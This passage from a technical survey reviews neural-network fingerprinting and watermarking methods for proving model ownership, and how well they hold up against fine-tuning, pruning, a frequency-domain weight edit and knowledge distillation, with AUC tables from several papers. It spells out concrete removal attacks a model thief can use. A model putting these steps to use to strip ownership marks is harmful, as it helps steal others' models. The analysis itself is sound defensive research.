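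Fine-tuning can change parts of a network without gradient updates. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using a running average and variance of the data, and these statistics drift towards those of any new dataset the thief trains on. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) mentions this drift in tests of TFP, a method for finding out which public pre-trained network a company built its classifier on. TFP crafts pairs of inputs that the pre-trained network treats alike and checks whether the classifier also answers them alike. The researchers kept the pre-trained layers frozen or fine-tuned the last one to five blocks of them. Identification generally became less accurate as they fine-tuned more blocks. Changing the last blocks weakened the signal a lot for ResNet-18 and two other networks, but mattered less for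 the rest.

### How little it takes near the boundary

A small shift in the logits can flip a label if the two leading classes are almost tied. Tamper detection methods use this to check whether someone has altered a model running in the cloud. They look for inputs whose labels change at the slightest interference, whereas an owner looking for stolen copies wants labels that stay the same. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He et al., 2024) proposed IBSF, which places its inputs where the boundaries of several classes meet. *SDBF* (Bai, Li et al., 2025) added a preference for places where the boundary is steep, because outputs there are highly sensitive to tampering.

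One SDBF test used a very mild fine-tune of an ImageNet classifier, changing only the last layer at a learning rate of 0.00001. Yang and colleagues started their fine-tuning at a rate a thousand times higher. A single query placed where ten classes nearly tie revealed the change 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 88.7 per cent for IBSF and 62.1 per cent for a single query near a boundary between just two classes.

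The SDBF results are compatible with AnaFP's formula, in which a steep boundary helps the owner, because the two methods place their queries differently. AnaFP's fingerprints sit some way past the boundary, where the new class already has a lead, while an SDBF query has almost none. Geng and colleagues call fingerprints at multi-class intersections "extremely vulnerable to model modifications", so IrisFP deliberately gives one class a lead there. In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) have since built a tamper test for large language models.

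### Adding noise first

A thief can also shake the network out of its settled state before fine-tuning. In the AnaFP tests, Yang and colleagues changed every weight $w$ like this:

$$w' = w + 0.09\,\sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's filters), and $z$ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.02, a typical change is 0.0018. The noise normally raises the loss, so the gradients are larger when training resumes. Fine-tuning then restores the accuracy but does not necessarily return the weights to their old values.

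### How much the scores fall

Yang and colleagues report these AUCs for the two versions of the attack:

| Method | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, noise first | CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, noise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| UAP | 0.868 | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| AKH | 0.848 | 0.716 | 0.838 | 0.829 |
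| GMFIP | 0.779 | 0.858 | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| IPGuard | 0.741 | 0.679 | 0.811 | 0.763 |
| MarginFinger | 0.658 | 0.586 | 0.667 | 0.653 |

At an AUC of 0.979, a randomly chosen independent model scores higher than a randomly chosen fine-tuned copy in about one of 48 comparisons. At IPGuard's AUC of 0.741, this happens in about one of four.

IPGuard did badly even against plain fine-tuning, which Cao and colleagues had tried with much better results. Accidental matches by independent models can't be the main cause, because the same 120 independent models matched fewer of IPGuard's fingerprints than pruned copies did, giving the pruned copies a score of 0.999. The fine-tuned copies must have lost matches that the pruned ones kept. A harsher fine-tuning recipe is one likely reason, and a different choice of $k$ may be another. IPGuard's CIFAR-10 result also had a standard deviation of 0.113 over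 the five runs, against 0.008 for AnaFP.

Adding noise to the weights made surprisingly little difference to most methods. Only AKH on CIFAR-10 lost clearly more than its run-to-run variation, and GMFIP did better with noise on both datasets, for no obvious reason. AnaFP's results are more notable because its surrogate pool held no copies with added noise. The noise may have made little difference because it left the network so close to its old weights that 200 epochs of training brought it back to much the same boundary. A thief could add more noise, but Yang and colleagues report only one level.

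Geng and colleagues tested IrisFP against fine-tuned copies and measured an AUC of 0.953 on CIFAR-100 and 0.982 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a rival method did slightly better against plain fine-tuning, but IrisFP did best when noise was added before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning did little to defeat most fingerprints in *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on a classifier of cat and dog photographs. AnaFP, AKH, LiteGuard and TFP all separated the fine-tuned copies perfectly from independent models, and adding noise before fine-tuning lowered AKH's AUC only to 0.983. MetaV, which trains its queries together with a verifier, was the one method that did poorly, with AUCs of 0.819 for plain fine-tuning and 0.787 with noise added first. AKH scored 1.000 against plain fine-tuning in this paper but 0.848 in another. An AUC against "fine-tuning" applies to one recipe on one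 dataset, and a thief may use a different recipe.

### A part of the weights that fine-tuning leaves alone

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning*, proved a guarantee of resistance to fine-tuning for certain patterns in the weights of a convolutional layer. Such a layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 weights for each input channel, across a map of features. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the features they cover and adds the results.

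The proof uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave, called its frequency component. Low frequencies describe slow changes across an image, and high frequencies describe fine detail.

The argument is simplest for a flat input, in which every position of a channel has the same value. All nine weights that read this channel receive the same number, so they get the same gradient. If one row of the filter is 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, a training step might add 0.03 to each weight, giving 0.53, −0.17 and 0.13. The differences between the weights stay the same after any number of steps, whatever flat inputs, labels or learning rate the thief chooses. The strength of a wave that completes a whole number of cycles across the filter depends only on those differences, because a constant adds as much to its crests as to its troughs, so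 fine-tuning on flat inputs never changes it.

In general, one training step changes the filter's component at frequency $(u,v)$ by

$$\Delta \mathcal{F}_W^{(uv)} = -\eta \sum_{u',v'} A_{uvu'v'}\; \frac{\partial \mathrm{Loss}}{\partial \overline{\mathcal{F}}_Y^{(u'v')}}\; \overline{\mathcal{F}}_X^{(u'v')}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_X$, $\mathcal{F}_Y$ and $\mathcal{F}_W$ are the frequency components of the layer's input, its output and its filter, and a bar marks a complex conjugate. The coefficient $A$ depends only on the frequencies, the filter size $K$ and the dimensions $M \times N$ of the feature map. For a flat input, only the term with $u' = v' = 0$ survives. Its coefficient contains the factor

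$$\frac{\sin(K u \pi / M)}{\sin(u \pi / M)}$$

and a matching one for $v$ and $N$. The first factor is zero when $u$ is $M/K$, $2M/K$ and so on, up to $(K-1)M/K$. For a 3 by 3 filter on a 9 by 9 map, the protected components are those where $u$ or $v$ is 3 or 6.

Real feature maps are not flat. Tang and colleagues extend the result to inputs that contain only the lowest few frequencies, but the change at each step is then only close to zero, and small changes can add up over thousands of steps. Ordinary layers don't meet even this looser condition, so the owner has to add a module alongside the main network that removes all but the lowest frequencies with a low-pass filter before the convolution. In the experiments this module had 256 filters, and their stable components served as the owner's mark. The method is therefore a watermark, as the title of the preprint, *Towards the Resistance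 of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, indicates.

The module also lowers accuracy. A thief could overwrite its weights, so Tang and colleagues trained the network to put every input into a meaningless extra class if someone adds noise to the module. With this defence, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.17 per cent, compared with 94.83 per cent without the watermark. Overwriting the weights then reduced it to 72.26 per cent. This was before any fine-tuning, which a thief would probably use to recover some of the lost accuracy.

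To check a suspect model, the owner reads the filters in its module and pairs them with the originals, since a thief may have shuffled them. The owner then counts how many components have a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 with their originals, meaning they point in nearly the same direction. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't affect this measure. Tang and colleagues took AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on two other datasets. Every component met the threshold in all four cases.

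This evidence is good for fine-tuning, but verification is white-box, so the method is of little use against a thief who only sells predictions. The theorem also applies only to gradient steps, not to added noise. If a filter's weights behave like independent random numbers, the noise in the AnaFP tests, at a level of 0.09, would lower the cosine similarity to about 0.996 before fine-tuning began. A noise level of 0.11 would lower it to about 0.994, below the threshold.

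### Changing the task

Fine-tuning can also change what kind of answer the model gives. Most vision networks consist of a backbone, which turns a picture into features and holds most of the weights, and a much smaller head, which turns the features into an answer. In the attack that Geng and colleagues call cross-task repurposing, the thief keeps the backbone $\mathcal{G}$, discards the head $\mathcal{H}$ and attaches a new one for another task:

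$$f(x) = \mathcal{H}(\mathcal{G}(x)) \quad \longrightarrow \quad f'(x) = \mathcal{H}'(\Psi(\mathcal{G}(x)))$$

The optional $\Psi$ stands for any layers that connect the two. The thief then fine-tunes the result, which needs less data than training from scratch because the backbone already extracts useful features.

The matching rate cannot be computed when fine-tuning changes the task from classification to object detection or segmentation. Suppose a fingerprint is an altered picture of a frog that the protected classifier labels "truck". An object detector built on the same backbone returns a list of boxes, each with a class, and a segmentation model returns a class for every pixel. Neither output is a single label that the owner can compare with "truck".

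UniReFP keeps only the list of classes that appear anywhere in the output. If a detector finds two dogs and a cat, the list is "dog, cat", and a segmentation map with dog and cat pixels gives the same list. UniReFP then converts each list into a vector whose entries sum to 1, here one half each for dog and cat.

The owner doesn't compare these vectors with a stored answer. UniReFP uses ten groups of ten fingerprints and tests whether the suspect gives similar answers within each group. For two vectors $s_u$ and $s_v$ the similarity is

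$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_u, s_v) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(s_u, s_v)}{\ln 2}$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Identical lists have a similarity of 1, lists with no class in common have 0, and the lists "dog, cat" and "dog" have about 0.69. The owner averages the similarity over all pairs in a group and then over the groups, and treats the suspect as pirated if the result is at least 0.5.

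To make the fingerprints, the owner needs a classifier on the protected backbone. If the protected model is a detector or a segmentation model, the owner freezes its backbone and trains a classification head on it for ten epochs. The owner then takes ordinary training pictures and adjusts small perturbations to them with four aims:

- The classifier should report the same five randomly chosen classes for every picture in a group.
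- The pictures in a group should produce similar features inside the backbone, since the backbone is what the thief keeps.
- Independently trained classifiers should give varied answers within the group.
- The perturbations should stay small.

Geng and colleagues tested this with a classifier, a detector and a segmentation model on each of three datasets, turning every model into the other two types. For each of the 18 combinations, they compared 50 repurposed copies with 50 independent models. The AUC was above 0.8 in every case and at least 0.97 in 13. For classifiers turned into detectors, it was 1.000, 0.993 and 0.988 on the three datasets. No existing method was directly comparable, so they applied the new scoring rule to TFP's fingerprints, which gave AUCs of 0.770, 0.916 and 0.912.

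The perturbations had to start from real pictures. When they started from random noise, the AUC for classifiers turned into detectors fell to 0.126 on one dataset, so independent models usually scored higher than the stolen ones.

Further modification weakens the evidence more for some kinds of repurposing than for others. Adding noise and fine-tuning after the repurposing left an AUC of 0.998 for a detector turned into a segmentation model, but 0.833 for a segmentation model turned into a classifier. Pruning 70 per cent of the backbone's weights before the repurposing gave an AUC of 0.753 in the second case.

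The scoring rule rewards consistency even when the classes are not the ones the owner chose, so an independent model that assigned every strange picture to the same class would get a perfect score. The third aim is meant to prevent this, but it can use only the classifiers that the owner trains, three per dataset in these tests.

UniReFP also assumes that the thief's model has the same classes as the owner's. Geng and colleagues don't expect it to work if a thief turns a model of animals into one of vehicles, and they know of no fingerprinting method that would. TFP may be a partial exception because it checks only whether two answers agree. Its 2021 tests included networks fine-tuned on new datasets, but all of them were classifiers. Neither method has been shown to work when a thief changes both the classes and the type of output, as someone who steals a backbone to build a different product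 may well do.

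## Pruning and other direct edits to the weights

Fine-tuning takes labelled pictures and a lot of computing, but a thief can also edit the weights of a stolen network directly, without any training. The usual edit is pruning, which sets the weights that seem least useful to zero. Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and so that they need less computing to run, so a pruned copy isn't suspicious in itself.

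Magnitude pruning, the simplest kind, treats small weights as the least useful. The thief chooses a sparsity (the share of weights to remove), sets that share of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest in absolute value, and leaves the rest unchanged. More elaborate methods estimate how much the loss would rise without each weight, but they choose little better. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) found that on MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, these methods gained at most about 2 percentage points of accuracy over magnitude pruning when used only to choose which weights to remove. Removing weights at random did far worse than either.

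Suppose a unit has four weights, 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02, and the thief prunes to 50 per cent sparsity. The two smallest in absolute value are −0.05 and 0.02, so these become zero. If every input is 1, the original output was

$$0.9 - 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.02 = 1.27$$

and the new output is $0.9 + 0.4 = 1.30$. Half the weights have gone, and the output has changed by 0.03. For any input $x$, the change is

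$$\Delta = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{pruned}} w_i x_i$$

Every term in the change contains a small weight, and terms of opposite sign partly cancel, as they do here. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the change in this example can't exceed 0.07. A network's logits come from many layers of such sums, so light pruning usually shifts them little, and a fingerprint that isn't close to the decision boundary usually keeps its label. Heavier pruning removes larger weights, and the errors in one layer carry into the next.

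Quantization has a similarly small effect. Converting a network to 8-bit integers rounds each weight to one of 256 levels. If a layer's weights range from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart, so no weight moves by more than about 0.004. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UAP method and tested it against pruning and quantization on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The verifier gives each suspect model a similarity score, which averaged at most 0.11 for any group of independent models. Pirated copies still scored above 0.88 after 8-bit conversion or after losing 20 to 60 per cent of their weights. Peng and colleagues suspect that these edits hardly move the decision boundary.

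### Single weights or whole filters

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. The network keeps its shape, so it runs faster only on software or hardware that can skip zeros. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as convolutional filters, and leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any computer.

Structured pruning disturbs a model's outputs more than pruning individual weights, because removing a filter also removes its large weights. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested both kinds in *Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (2025), using AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 to 88.33 per cent accuracy. Pruning 60 per cent of the weights left accuracy at 88.35 per cent, and 95.30 per cent of IPGuard's fingerprints still matched. Pruning filters at a rate of only 2/16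 lowered accuracy to 85.60 per cent and matches to 78.00 per cent. Scores for UAP fingerprints and for a method based on DeepFool, another way of making adversarial examples, also fell further under filter pruning.

Filter pruning can also ruin a network's accuracy. The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained fell from 85.94 to 24.81 per cent accuracy at a pruning rate of 1/16, and to 10.23 per cent at 2/16, about chance level for ten classes. Each ResNet block adds its input to its output, so their channels must correspond. Cao and colleagues therefore did not prune the last layer of each block, and they retrained the network after pruning. The accuracy of their ResNet-20, a much smaller network, fell only from 91 to 88 per cent when they removed 7/16 of the filters in the other layers.

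### Scores against pruned copies

Yang and colleagues used global unstructured pruning in the AnaFP tests, which means that they ranked all the network's weights together instead of layer by layer. The AUCs for pruning alone, without retraining, and for pruning followed by fine-tuning were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, pruning | CIFAR-10, then fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, pruning | CIFAR-100, then fine-tuning | MNIST, pruning | MNIST, then fine-tuning |
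|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| ADV-TRA | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.953 | 0.898 | 0.971 | 0.953 |
| UAP | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.897 | 0.859 | 0.981 | 0.976 |
| AKH | 0.999 | 0.701 | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| GMFIP | 0.999 | 0.819 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.978 | 0.873 |
| IPGuard | 0.999 | 0.671 | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.924 | 0.922 |
| MarginFinger | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.737 | 0.553 | 0.708 | 0.586 |

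Pruning alone did not help the thief on CIFAR-10, where every fingerprinting method scored at least 0.999. On CIFAR-100 the scores ranged from 0.737 to 0.963. Each attack has 20 copies made with different random seeds, but magnitude pruning is not random, so these figures may come from fewer than 20 distinct pruned models. If the copies were made by ranking the weights by size at nine levels of sparsity, at most nine of them can be distinct.

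Geng and colleagues followed the same pruning recipe and found that pruning can badly hurt fingerprints on some networks. Even on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, AKH scored 0.876 against pruned copies, compared with 0.999 in the AnaFP tests. Among large networks, the lowest scores came from a ViT-B/16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Against pruned copies of this network, IrisFP scored 0.829, ADV-TRA 0.765, UAP 0.705, IPGuard 0.692 and AKH 0.679. Fine-tuned copies were much easier to catch, with three of the rival methods scoring between 0.938 and 0.979. Pruning therefore hurt the fingerprints more than fine-tuning did on this network, whereas fine-tuning hurt them more on the CIFAR-10 network in the AnaFP tests.

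### Are the heavily pruned copies still worth stealing?

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues report accuracies for their pruned copies, so it isn't clear that all the copies would be accurate enough for a thief to sell. Saikumar and Varghese measured how magnitude pruning without retraining affects a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 that started at 91.57 per cent accuracy.

| Sparsity | Accuracy after pruning (%) | Accuracy after recalibration (%) |
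|---|---|---|
| 40% | 89.98 | 91.25 |
| 50% | 88.44 | 90.66 |
| 60% | 85.24 | 89.49 |
| 70% | 78.79 | 86.65 |
| 80% | 54.01 | 78.50 |
| 90% | 11.79 | 49.16 |

They trace much of the loss to the batch normalisation layers. Removing weights makes the signals inside the network vary less from one image to the next. Batch normalisation still divides them by the spread it recorded before pruning, so it doesn't restore the lost variation. If each layer keeps 90 per cent of the variance, 25 layers keep $0.9^{25}$, or about 7 per cent. With 90 per cent of the weights removed, the last layers reacted so little to their input that the network put over 99.4 per cent of the images into one class.

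The third column shows the effect of a repair that a thief could make in minutes. Saikumar and Varghese ran 6,400 training images through the pruned network and recorded new averages and variances for the batch normalisation layers, without changing any trained weight.

Under Cao and colleagues' 3-point limit, the ResNet-20 could lose 40 per cent of its weights without repair and 60 per cent with recalibration. They also stopped pruning their own CIFAR-10 classifier at 40 per cent, even though they retrained it afterwards. Five of the nine sparsity levels in the AnaFP tests are above 40 per cent.

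The AnaFP network, a ResNet-18, has roughly 40 times as many weights as a ResNet-20, so more of them may be redundant. Results for other networks vary widely. Zhang and colleagues removed 60 per cent of the weights from a VGG16, another convolutional network, and its accuracy stayed at 90 per cent, but removing the same share from their ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy from 85.94 to 71.09 per cent.

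The 20 pruned CIFAR-10 copies and 120 independent models make 2,400 pairs, so an AUC of 0.999 means that only two or three pairs were ranked in the wrong order. A network that gave almost every input the same label would match only the fingerprints with that label, and would probably score below many independent models. The ResNet-18 therefore seems to have kept most of its boundary even at 90 per cent sparsity, whatever its accuracy was. Excluding any unusable copies from the test would probably leave the AUC as high or higher.

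The low scores on CIFAR-100 and the vision transformer are harder to interpret because some of the copies that escaped detection may have been too inaccurate to sell. If so, the tests overstate what a thief gains from pruning alone. Reporting each copy's accuracy beside its matching rate would settle this.

### Pruning and then fine-tuning

A thief who prunes a network heavily will normally repair it with further training, which can move the decision boundary more than the pruning did. Like added noise, pruning raises the errors on ordinary images, which makes the subsequent weight updates larger. If the thief also holds the pruned weights at zero, training can't restore the original network and has to get the same answers from the remaining weights.

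The four-weight example shows how the repair can miss the fingerprints. After pruning, the all-ones input gives 1.30 instead of 1.27. Training on that input lowers the two remaining weights equally, to 0.885 and 0.385, and the output is 1.27 again. Now take an input that is the same except that its second value is −1. The original network gave

$$0.9 + 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.02 = 1.37$$

The pruned network gives 1.30, and the repaired one gives 1.27. Repair has corrected the output for the training input but moved the output for this input further from its original value. Repair can do the same to fingerprint inputs, because the thief can't train on them. Training on ordinary labelled pictures also does nothing to preserve the odd labels that fingerprints rely on.

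The CIFAR-10 scores fit this account. Fine-tuning after pruning lowered IPGuard's score from 0.999 to 0.671 and MarginFinger's from 1.000 to 0.638, but AnaFP's by only 0.011. Most of the loss comes from the fine-tuning, though. Compared with fine-tuning alone, pruning first lowered AKH from 0.848 to 0.701 and ADV-TRA from 0.923 to 0.857, but AnaFP, UAP and GMFIP scored slightly higher. On CIFAR-100, AKH and GMFIP also scored higher when the thief pruned first. The order of attacks matters against some fingerprints, and more modification does not always hide a copy better.

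The evidence for this attack is stronger on the vision transformer. After pruning and fine-tuning, three of the rival methods scored between 0.731 and 0.801, slightly above their scores against copies that were only pruned. Fine-tuning normally restores much of the accuracy lost to pruning, so a thief is more likely to be able to sell these copies. The thief can also use the pruned network to teach a new one, which is a distillation attack.

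### Editing the high frequencies of the filters

Pruning selects weights by size, but Zhang and colleagues used frequency to choose what to change in an attack designed specifically against ownership tests. The attack applies the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform with real-valued coefficients, to a block of weights. The transform is reversible, so an attacker can change a few coefficients and convert the block back into weights.

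The attack has four steps:

1. Take the filters of one of the network's front convolutional layers.
2. Apply the cosine transform to each filter along its height, its width and its input channels.
3. Set the coefficients at the high-frequency end to a fixed value $V$.
4. Reverse the transform and put the new filters back into the network.

A filter with two weights shows why this edit may have little effect on ordinary pictures. If the weights are $a$ and $b$, the low-frequency coefficient is $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and the high-frequency one is $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. For weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the coefficients are 0.566 and 0.141. Setting the high-frequency coefficient to 1 and converting back gives weights of about 1.107 and −0.307. Their sum is still 0.8, so inputs of 1 and 1 produce 0.8 before and after the edit. Inputs of 1 and 0 produced 0.5 before and produce 1.107 after. The edit therefore preserves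 the filter's response to smooth regions of a picture but changes its response to sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which are common in adversarial examples.

The table below shows the effects of changing the highest-frequency third of the coefficients on the CIFAR-10 AlexNet. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns show how closely the edited copy still matched each kind of fingerprint.

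| Value $V$ | Accuracy | IPGuard | DeepFool | UAP | Front-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.33 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.3 | 88.02 | 72.00 | 77.80 | 46.46 | 83.33 |
| 0.5 | 88.05 | 63.20 | 72.70 | 39.64 | 70.91 |
| 0.7 | 87.87 | 54.10 | 63.23 | 40.24 | 59.65 |
| 1 | 87.61 | 39.10 | 51.52 | 44.64 | 46.87 |

The last column shows a white-box fingerprint, which compares the weights themselves. A white-box watermark, tested on a separately trained AlexNet, fell from 100 to 69.14 per cent, while that network's accuracy fell from 83.09 to 82.21 per cent. In the IPGuard test, the edit removed about 61 per cent of the matches and lowered accuracy by 0.72 points, whereas pruning 60 per cent of the weights had removed under 5 per cent of the matches. The edit needs no training data and almost no computation.

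Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. First, high-frequency coefficients hold the fine detail that shapes the decision boundary, while low-frequency ones hold the features that classification mainly depends on. When they set the lowest-frequency third to zero instead, accuracy fell to 19.31 per cent. Second, reversing the transform spreads each change over the whole filter, so weight-based methods also fail.

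The first part of this explanation fits the two-weight example, but it is incomplete. With $V = 1$, transforming only height and width left the network at 67.51 per cent accuracy, and adding the channel direction raised accuracy to 87.61 per cent. The first layer's channels are red, green and blue, but in later layers the order of the channels is arbitrary, so a "high frequency" along that direction has no obvious link to detail in the picture.

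A matching rate of 39.10 per cent could still be enough to identify a stolen copy, since no independent model in the CIFAR-10 tests by Cao and colleagues matched more than 9 per cent of IPGuard's points. Zhang and colleagues give no IPGuard rates for independent models, so their test shows a large loss of evidence but doesn't establish that owners would fail to recognise the copy.

The methods were compared only on this one small network. On other networks, the edit lowered accuracy by only 0.65 points for a ResNet-18 and 0.60 for a VGG16, but by 4 points for a simple network with two convolutional layers. For those networks, the only fingerprint tested was Zhang and colleagues' own. The comparison does not include AnaFP and IrisFP, which came later. The attack also relies on weights with a spatial or sequential order, so it may not work on other architectures.

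### A fingerprint in the low frequencies

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that builds the fingerprint from the coefficients the attack leaves unchanged. The owner transforms the filters of a front layer, usually the first, and collects the lowest two thirds of the coefficients into a vector. The owner then uses a random matrix generated from their identity to compress this vector into a fingerprint, and registers the fingerprint with a trusted third party. To check a suspect model, the third party computes its fingerprint the same way and measures the cosine similarity between the two.

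The similarity stayed at 100 per cent after the high-frequency attack and above 97 per cent after pruning and fine-tuning, on all four networks and all four datasets tested. Separately trained networks scored 6.27 and 2.51 per cent in the two comparisons reported. The 100 per cent score is expected, because the high-frequency attack changes only the top third of the coefficients, which the fingerprint ignores. When the fingerprint used all the coefficients, the similarity fell to 48.94 per cent.

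Zhang and colleagues also simulated a thief who knows the method and replaces randomly chosen coefficients with random values. The thief had to change 40 per cent of the coefficients to get the similarity below 50 per cent, which cut accuracy to 31.69 per cent. A thief could instead reorder the filters of a layer, and the matching channels of the next, which leaves every output of the network unchanged but scrambles a fingerprint that depends on their order. Tang and colleagues paired up filters before comparing them for this reason, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such step and didn't test reordering. Their method is white-box, like the watermark that Tang and colleagues designed.

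## Knowledge distillation

Fine-tuning and pruning keep most of the stolen weights in some form, whereas knowledge distillation transfers the model's skill to a new network without them. The thief trains this network from random starting weights to give the same answers as the stolen one. Engineers call the network that supplies the answers the teacher and the new network the student. They mostly use distillation legitimately, to turn a large model into a smaller, cheaper one.

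### How a student learns from a teacher

The procedure has four steps:

1. The thief collects pictures, which need no labels. They make up the transfer set.
2. The thief runs every picture through the teacher and records the outputs.
3. The thief softens these outputs by dividing the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax.
4. The thief trains the student until its own softened outputs match the teacher's.

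If the teacher's logits are $Z_i$ and the student's are $Z'_i$, the softened probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{Z'_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z'_j/T}}$$

and the loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, multiplied by $T^2$:

$$\mathrm{Loss} = T^2 \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that softening produces. Some versions add the ordinary cross-entropy loss on true labels, if the thief has any.

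Suppose the teacher gives a picture logits of 10 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for horse. Without softening, at $T = 1$, its probabilities are 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.00005. At $T = 5$ they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which makes it easier to see that the teacher rates dog as more likely than horse.

A half-trained student with logits of 5, 0 and 0 already predicts cat but treats dog and horse alike. At $T = 5$ its probabilities are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, the divergence is 0.054, and the loss is about 1.35. At $T = 1$ the loss is only 0.006. The student ought to raise its dog logit, but the gradient there, $T(q_i - p_i)$, is about −0.16 at $T = 5$ and only −0.00004 at $T = 1$, so training on this picture at $T = 1$ barely changes that logit.

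A thief who sees only the teacher's probabilities can still soften them by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one. If the teacher returns only its top label, there is nothing to soften, and the student trains on "cat" as though it were a true label. In the example, this pushes dog and horse down equally, so the student doesn't learn which of the two has the higher teacher probability.

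### Why this is hard on fingerprints

A fingerprint built from a model's weights cannot be matched against a distilled student, which may not even have the same number of layers. Black-box fingerprints can still be tried, but they rely on the student having reproduced the teacher's decision boundary in regions where distillation did not train it to match.

Distillation differs from fine-tuning in how the logit shift $\varepsilon$ in AnaFP's formula changes during training. A thief who fine-tunes starts with an exact copy, so the shift at a fingerprint starts at zero and grows. A student starts out unrelated to the teacher, so the shift is large everywhere, and training reduces it. The loss acts only on the transfer images. With 50,000 of them, the thief trains the student to match the teacher at 50,000 points in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the student's output at a fingerprint depends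 on how it generalizes from those points.

A student inherits only one thing that an independent model lacks, which is the information in the teacher's outputs beyond the true labels. If the thief distils on the owner's own training pictures, that may be very little, because at $T = 1$ a long-trained network's outputs for those pictures are almost the same as the true labels. The student then receives nearly the same training as an independent model, and a fingerprint test may well fail to tell them apart. On pictures the teacher has never seen, its outputs contain mistakes and uncertainty particular to that network, and the student copies more of these.

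Distillation takes the thief more work than the other attacks. In the AnaFP tests, the CIFAR-10 students trained for 600 epochs, as many as the protected model. A thief who trains a student of the same size therefore saves the cost of labels and the work of finding a training recipe, but no computing.

### Scores against distilled copies

Yang and colleagues report the lowest scores in their AnaFP comparison for distillation, with and without pruning the teacher first:

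| Method | CIFAR-10, distilled | CIFAR-10, pruned first | CIFAR-100, distilled | CIFAR-100, pruned first | MNIST, distilled | MNIST, pruned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 0.756 | 0.689 | 0.596 | 0.574 | 0.792 | 0.788 |
| UAP | 0.679 | 0.625 | 0.598 | 0.583 | 0.635 | 0.610 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.660 | 0.633 | 0.561 | 0.544 | 0.596 | 0.602 |
| AKH | 0.616 | 0.636 | 0.592 | 0.601 | 0.765 | 0.759 |
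| GMFIP | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.548 | 0.516 | 0.696 | 0.651 |
| IPGuard | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.461 | 0.496 | 0.535 | 0.517 |
| MarginFinger | 0.554 | 0.543 | 0.519 | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.570 |

On CIFAR-10, AnaFP had the best AUC, 0.756, so an independent model outscores a distilled copy in about one comparison out of four. On CIFAR-100, no method got above 0.601, and AnaFP's AUC was 0.596, so it ranks about two pairs in five wrongly, which makes the test of little use to an owner.

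AnaFP's surrogate pool included distilled students with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 architectures, so the method could account for this attack. However, its proof considers only the fingerprint's label and the original label. On CIFAR-100, any of the other 98 classes can overtake both in a student, which may partly explain the worse result on that dataset.

Pruning the teacher before distillation helped the attacker only a little. AnaFP lost 0.067 on CIFAR-10 and 0.022 on CIFAR-100, while AKH, GMFIP and IPGuard scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10. Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs. Pruning alone had barely affected the CIFAR-10 fingerprints, so a pruned teacher's outputs probably still resembled the original's. A heavily pruned teacher would also pass its errors on to the student. Yang and colleagues do not report the sparsity of the pruned teachers or the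 accuracy of any student.

### Why IrisFP scored so much higher

Against distilled copies of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where AnaFP had scored 0.596, Geng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.927 for IrisFP. The same four researchers wrote both papers, and the set-ups look alike at first:

| | AnaFP tests | IrisFP tests |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | ResNet-18, 600 epochs | ResNet-18, 600 epochs |
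| Distillation loss | KL divergence, $T = 1$ | KL divergence, $T = 1$ |
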